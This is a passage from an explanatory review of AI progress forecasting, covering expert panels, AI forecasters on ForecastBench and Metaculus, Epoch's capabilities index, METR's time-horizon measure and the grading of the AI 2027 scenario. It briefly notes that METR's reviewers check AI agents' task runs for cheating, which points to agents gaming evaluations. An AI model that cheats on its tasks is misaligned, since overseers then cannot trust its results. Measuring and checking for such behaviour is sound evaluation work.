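Panelists also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order clearly did not count under the question's wording, because Anthropic had already released the models, but many decision makers would want a forecast like this to cover such an event.

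### Where the panel was too slow

LEAP's short-term forecasts have proved inaccurate, which suggests that the AI Digest's success was not due only to its short horizon. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of fifteen, so the jump may look larger than it was.

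Something similar happened with time horizons, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, the testing organization METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

In August and September 2025, panelists estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians had solved only one of them in 25 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a median expert forecast of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less for 2040. Some of those with low estimates argued that such problems need deep new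 concepts, which the current kind of AI could not produce.

AI solved a Millennium Prize problem within about a year. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. Independent mathematicians checked every step with several verification programs the next day.

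LEAP's question may be less simple to resolve formally. Several panelists gave low estimates for 2027 and 2030 because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Nobody had claimed either prize by early December 2026. The question's wording suggests that it is about the mathematics, in which case AI met it well before the end of 2027. If it depends on an award instead, those panelists may turn out to be right because of the waiting period rather than any limit on AI.

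One in ten events forecast at 10% should happen, so a single such event doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. But the misses keep going in the same direction, which is a more serious problem. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. He counts his own forecasts among those that were too low. Anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate after 18 months of it, so the company leaders' accuracy is weak evidence that they forecast well in general.

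### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves, and the Forecasting Research Institute compares them with superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

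"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data do not rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing that the two are equal. The institute also warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. To compare those with AI forecasts on newer questions, it relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the outcome, complains mainly in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 baseline came from individuals who worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and keep revising. It also suspects that AI systems copy the markets. In an earlier test, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

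Metaculus runs a test that avoids several of these problems with ForecastBench. Each season, ten professional forecasters and many AI bots answer the same new questions. In the spring 2026 round, the professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots. Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability it gave the actual outcome to the probability the professional team gave it. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

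The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. They improved to −1.25 in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer. The professionals' remaining lead was well within what chance could explain. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin", which the 2026 results no longer support. Individual professionals kept more of an edge, and four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

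Most of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, and argues that researchers should find out how far its accuracy falls on other kinds. He begins with conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress are conditional too, and they extend decades ahead, a range at which neither people nor AI systems have a track record.

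## Trend extrapolation, capability measures and scenarios since 2021

The agenda proposed a public repository of every suggested indicator. Nobody has built one, but Epoch AI comes close on the technical side. The group publishes free databases of AI models, with estimates of the computing power and data used to train them, and also tracks chips, data centers and benchmark scores. In 2024 it estimated that the compute used to train the largest models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. At that rate, compute increases about 1,000 to 3,000 times in five years.

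Epoch's data cover the inputs to AI much better than AI's effects on society, which the agenda also proposed including in the repository. Many of the compute figures are outside estimates because leading companies rarely publish their own.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Compute alone is a poor guide to what a model can do, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The best models then score so high that the test no longer separates them, so forecasters have to join many short series of scores.

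Item response theory, which only two of the agenda's panelists rated, offers a way to do this. It gives the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a, called discrimination, sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. If θ equals b, the probability of success is 50%. If θ is one unit above b, the probability is 73% when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2. Statisticians can't observe these three quantities directly, so they estimate them by finding the values that best fit the actual results across all test-takers and items together.

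Epoch's Capabilities Index, launched in 2025, treats each AI model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a single test item. Here P is the share of the benchmark that the model gets right, θ is the model's general capability, and b is the benchmark's difficulty.

Suppose an old model took only benchmark A, a new model took only benchmark B, and each scored 50%. Those scores can't be compared on their own, but they can be if a third model took both benchmarks. Say it scored 88% on A and 27% on B. With a equal to 1 for both benchmarks, A lies two units below the third model's ability and B lies one unit above it, so B is three units harder than A. Since the old and new models each scored 50% on their own benchmark, the new model is also three units more capable than the old one.

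The units are arbitrary because adding the same number to every θ and b changes no probability. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

A forecaster can extend this line much as Russell and Norvig extended the chess ratings. But the index gives each model only one number, so a system that is brilliant at mathematics and poor at office work may get the same number as one that is fairly good at both. The index also needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks, because the curve is almost flat near 100% and a score there barely shows how far a model's ability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty.

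### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has a unit that is easier to grasp. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

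P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. The formula has the same form as the item response theory formula, but METR sets a task's difficulty by how long people take instead of estimating it from the AI systems' results.

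METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses two common misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't imply a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

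When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR introduced the measure, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the team saw signs of faster growth in 2024. To extrapolate, a forecaster multiplies the starting horizon by 2 to the power m/d, where m is the number of months ahead and d is the doubling time in months. In December 2025 METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was just under five hours. Starting from five hours gives:

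| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 8 hours | 12 hours |
| December 2026 | 16 hours | 40 hours |
| December 2027 | 54 hours | 320 hours |

A difference of three months in the doubling time makes the forecast for 2027 six times longer.

The task set METR used in spring 2026 could not have been used to tell which December forecast was right. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The timing suggests that the model had scored near or above that limit. If so, progress was ahead of both trend lines, since the four-month line does not reach 16 hours until July and the seven-month line until December.

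METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20. It adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

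### How far the horizon can be trusted

Long tasks are expensive to build and even more expensive to time. The set METR introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

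METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

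This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The error does change the estimated date when AI will reach a particular horizon. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which is about five months of progress at the faster rate and more than eight at the slower one. The slope could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because the human times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

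Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used item response theory to estimate how hard the tasks were for 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

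A larger problem is that the horizon depends on the type of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's set. The author had expected a factor of four. On randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies, horizons are a half to a third as long as on METR's set. By these ratios, a model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of eight working weeks on easily checked software tasks and about five to eight hours on a typical company task.

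METR's tasks also come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and unwritten knowledge. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of only running automatic tests. The November update has similar results for tasks that require judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

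### AI 2027 as a hybrid forecast

The agenda's panel scored hybrid methods highest for importance, and the best-known later example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). It describes a fictional American company that automates its own coding and then builds superintelligence during 2027. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the part up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and repeated the process. They drew on trend extrapolations, wargames and comments from experts, and later wrote a second, more hopeful ending. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

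A separate timelines model estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to replace a company's best programmers. One version extended the trend in METR's horizon to the length the authors judged such a coder would need, then adjusted for the delay before companies release their models and for AI speeding up its own development. Another version predicted when AI would reach the top of the RE-Bench benchmark, then added the authors' estimates of how long it would take to close the remaining gaps to real work. They ran both versions many times with different input values to get a range of dates.

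Eli Lifland, a co-author, then set his own median forecast at 2030, later than the model's December 2028, to allow for mistakes in the model. The agenda's panel had considered this kind of expert adjustment very feasible.

The main criticism, published by the blogger titotal in June 2025, was about the shape of the curve. In many of the runs, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years.

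On such a curve, the starting point matters little. Going from one hour to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings, or 6.9T. Starting from 15 minutes takes 13 doublings, or 7.5T. A fourfold difference in the starting point moves the date by less than three months, compared with nine months if doublings took a constant 4.5 months. Titotal argued that the assumed curve drove the results and had little support in the data, and pointed out that a graph the forecasters had shared did not match their model.

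The team accepted some corrections, including the one about the graph. It defended the upward bend by arguing that an AI able to do any task a person can do would have no finite horizon, so the curve must steepen at some point. This is a decent reason to expect a bend eventually, but it doesn't establish when the bend will come or why each doubling should take 10% less time. In August 2026 the team acknowledged that relying on time horizons had huge weaknesses, partly because people disagree so much about the bend, and added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

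### How the scenario's predictions turned out

*AI 2027* contained enough numbers for its authors to grade it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the nonprofit behind the scenario, compares the pace of real progress with the predicted pace. These are some of the results:

| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
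| Leading company's annualized revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Top company's lead over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench score started at 72%, so it rose by only about a fifth of the predicted 13 points. On METR's 80% horizon, progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the trajectory in the faulty graph. Training compute was hard to grade. The authors' best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they were very unsure.

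Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged over categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute and they did not want those to dominate. A plain average of the predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They graded their own work and chose the weights themselves, but they led with the lowest of these figures. In a July update to the same post, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) raised the 65% estimate to about 75%.

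Outside the scenario, three members of the team made named forecasts in the AI Digest's survey for 2025 and ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Staff could choose whether to share their names, so the full group may have done less well.

The team's forecasts have moved a lot in both directions. They moved later during 2025, but in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary to automate coding from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. His median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This revision combined new measurements with his impression of the model, without a formula for weighting the impression.

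A bigger revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, the probability of such a large speed-up by November had been below 4%. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's entire research staff during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

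They seem right to treat the miss as a sign that their model was wrong and to look for the reason. But the new forecast depends heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which outsiders can't properly check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

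### Use by decision makers

RAND's April 2026 review is a synthesis of forecasting methods rather than a systematic review. Language models drafted most of it, and human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. It describes the infrastructure for AI forecasting as immature. Sarma and colleagues want independent bodies to test influential models the way other experts test climate and economic models, by challenging the main assumptions, varying the inputs and comparing predictions with outcomes. The closest thing to such a test of *AI 2027* came from an unpaid blogger. Sarma and colleagues also say that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict.

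The review also argues that officials have made little use of forecasts because knowing an event has a 20% chance doesn't help them judge whether a given action would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional questions, such as how AI timelines would shift under different investment or diplomatic strategies. They also suggest that governments agree in advance on events that would trigger a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. Redwood Research's estimate suggests that AI may already do this when the results are easy to check but is still far from doing it in ordinary company work, so a trigger needs to be worded as exactly as any other forecasting target.

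Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) applied the conditional approach in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast the US economy. Respondents gave one set of unconditional forecasts and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

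In every group, the median forecast for annual economic growth was 2.5%, not far above official projections. In the rapid-progress scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5% by 2050 and a fall in the share of adults working or looking for work from 62% to 55%. They disagreed much more about this scenario than about the general forecast. Most of the disagreement over long-run outcomes came from different views about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how quickly it would arrive. If so, even perfect forecasts of AI capabilities would leave most of the disagreement about the economy unresolved.

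Respondents also predicted how six policies would affect growth and employment, and said which ones they supported. Among economists, 72% favored retraining workers for AI, 37% a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. The public was more willing than economists to support the broader measures as well as retraining. An official could use these answers without first deciding which scenario is most likely.

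Forecasters do reach officials. Karger and colleagues thank the audience of a seminar at the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic projections for Congress, and the AI Futures Project lists testimony that Kokotajlo gave to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026. Neither is evidence that a forecast changed a decision. Establishing that would require a record of what officials had planned before they saw the forecast and why they then did something else.
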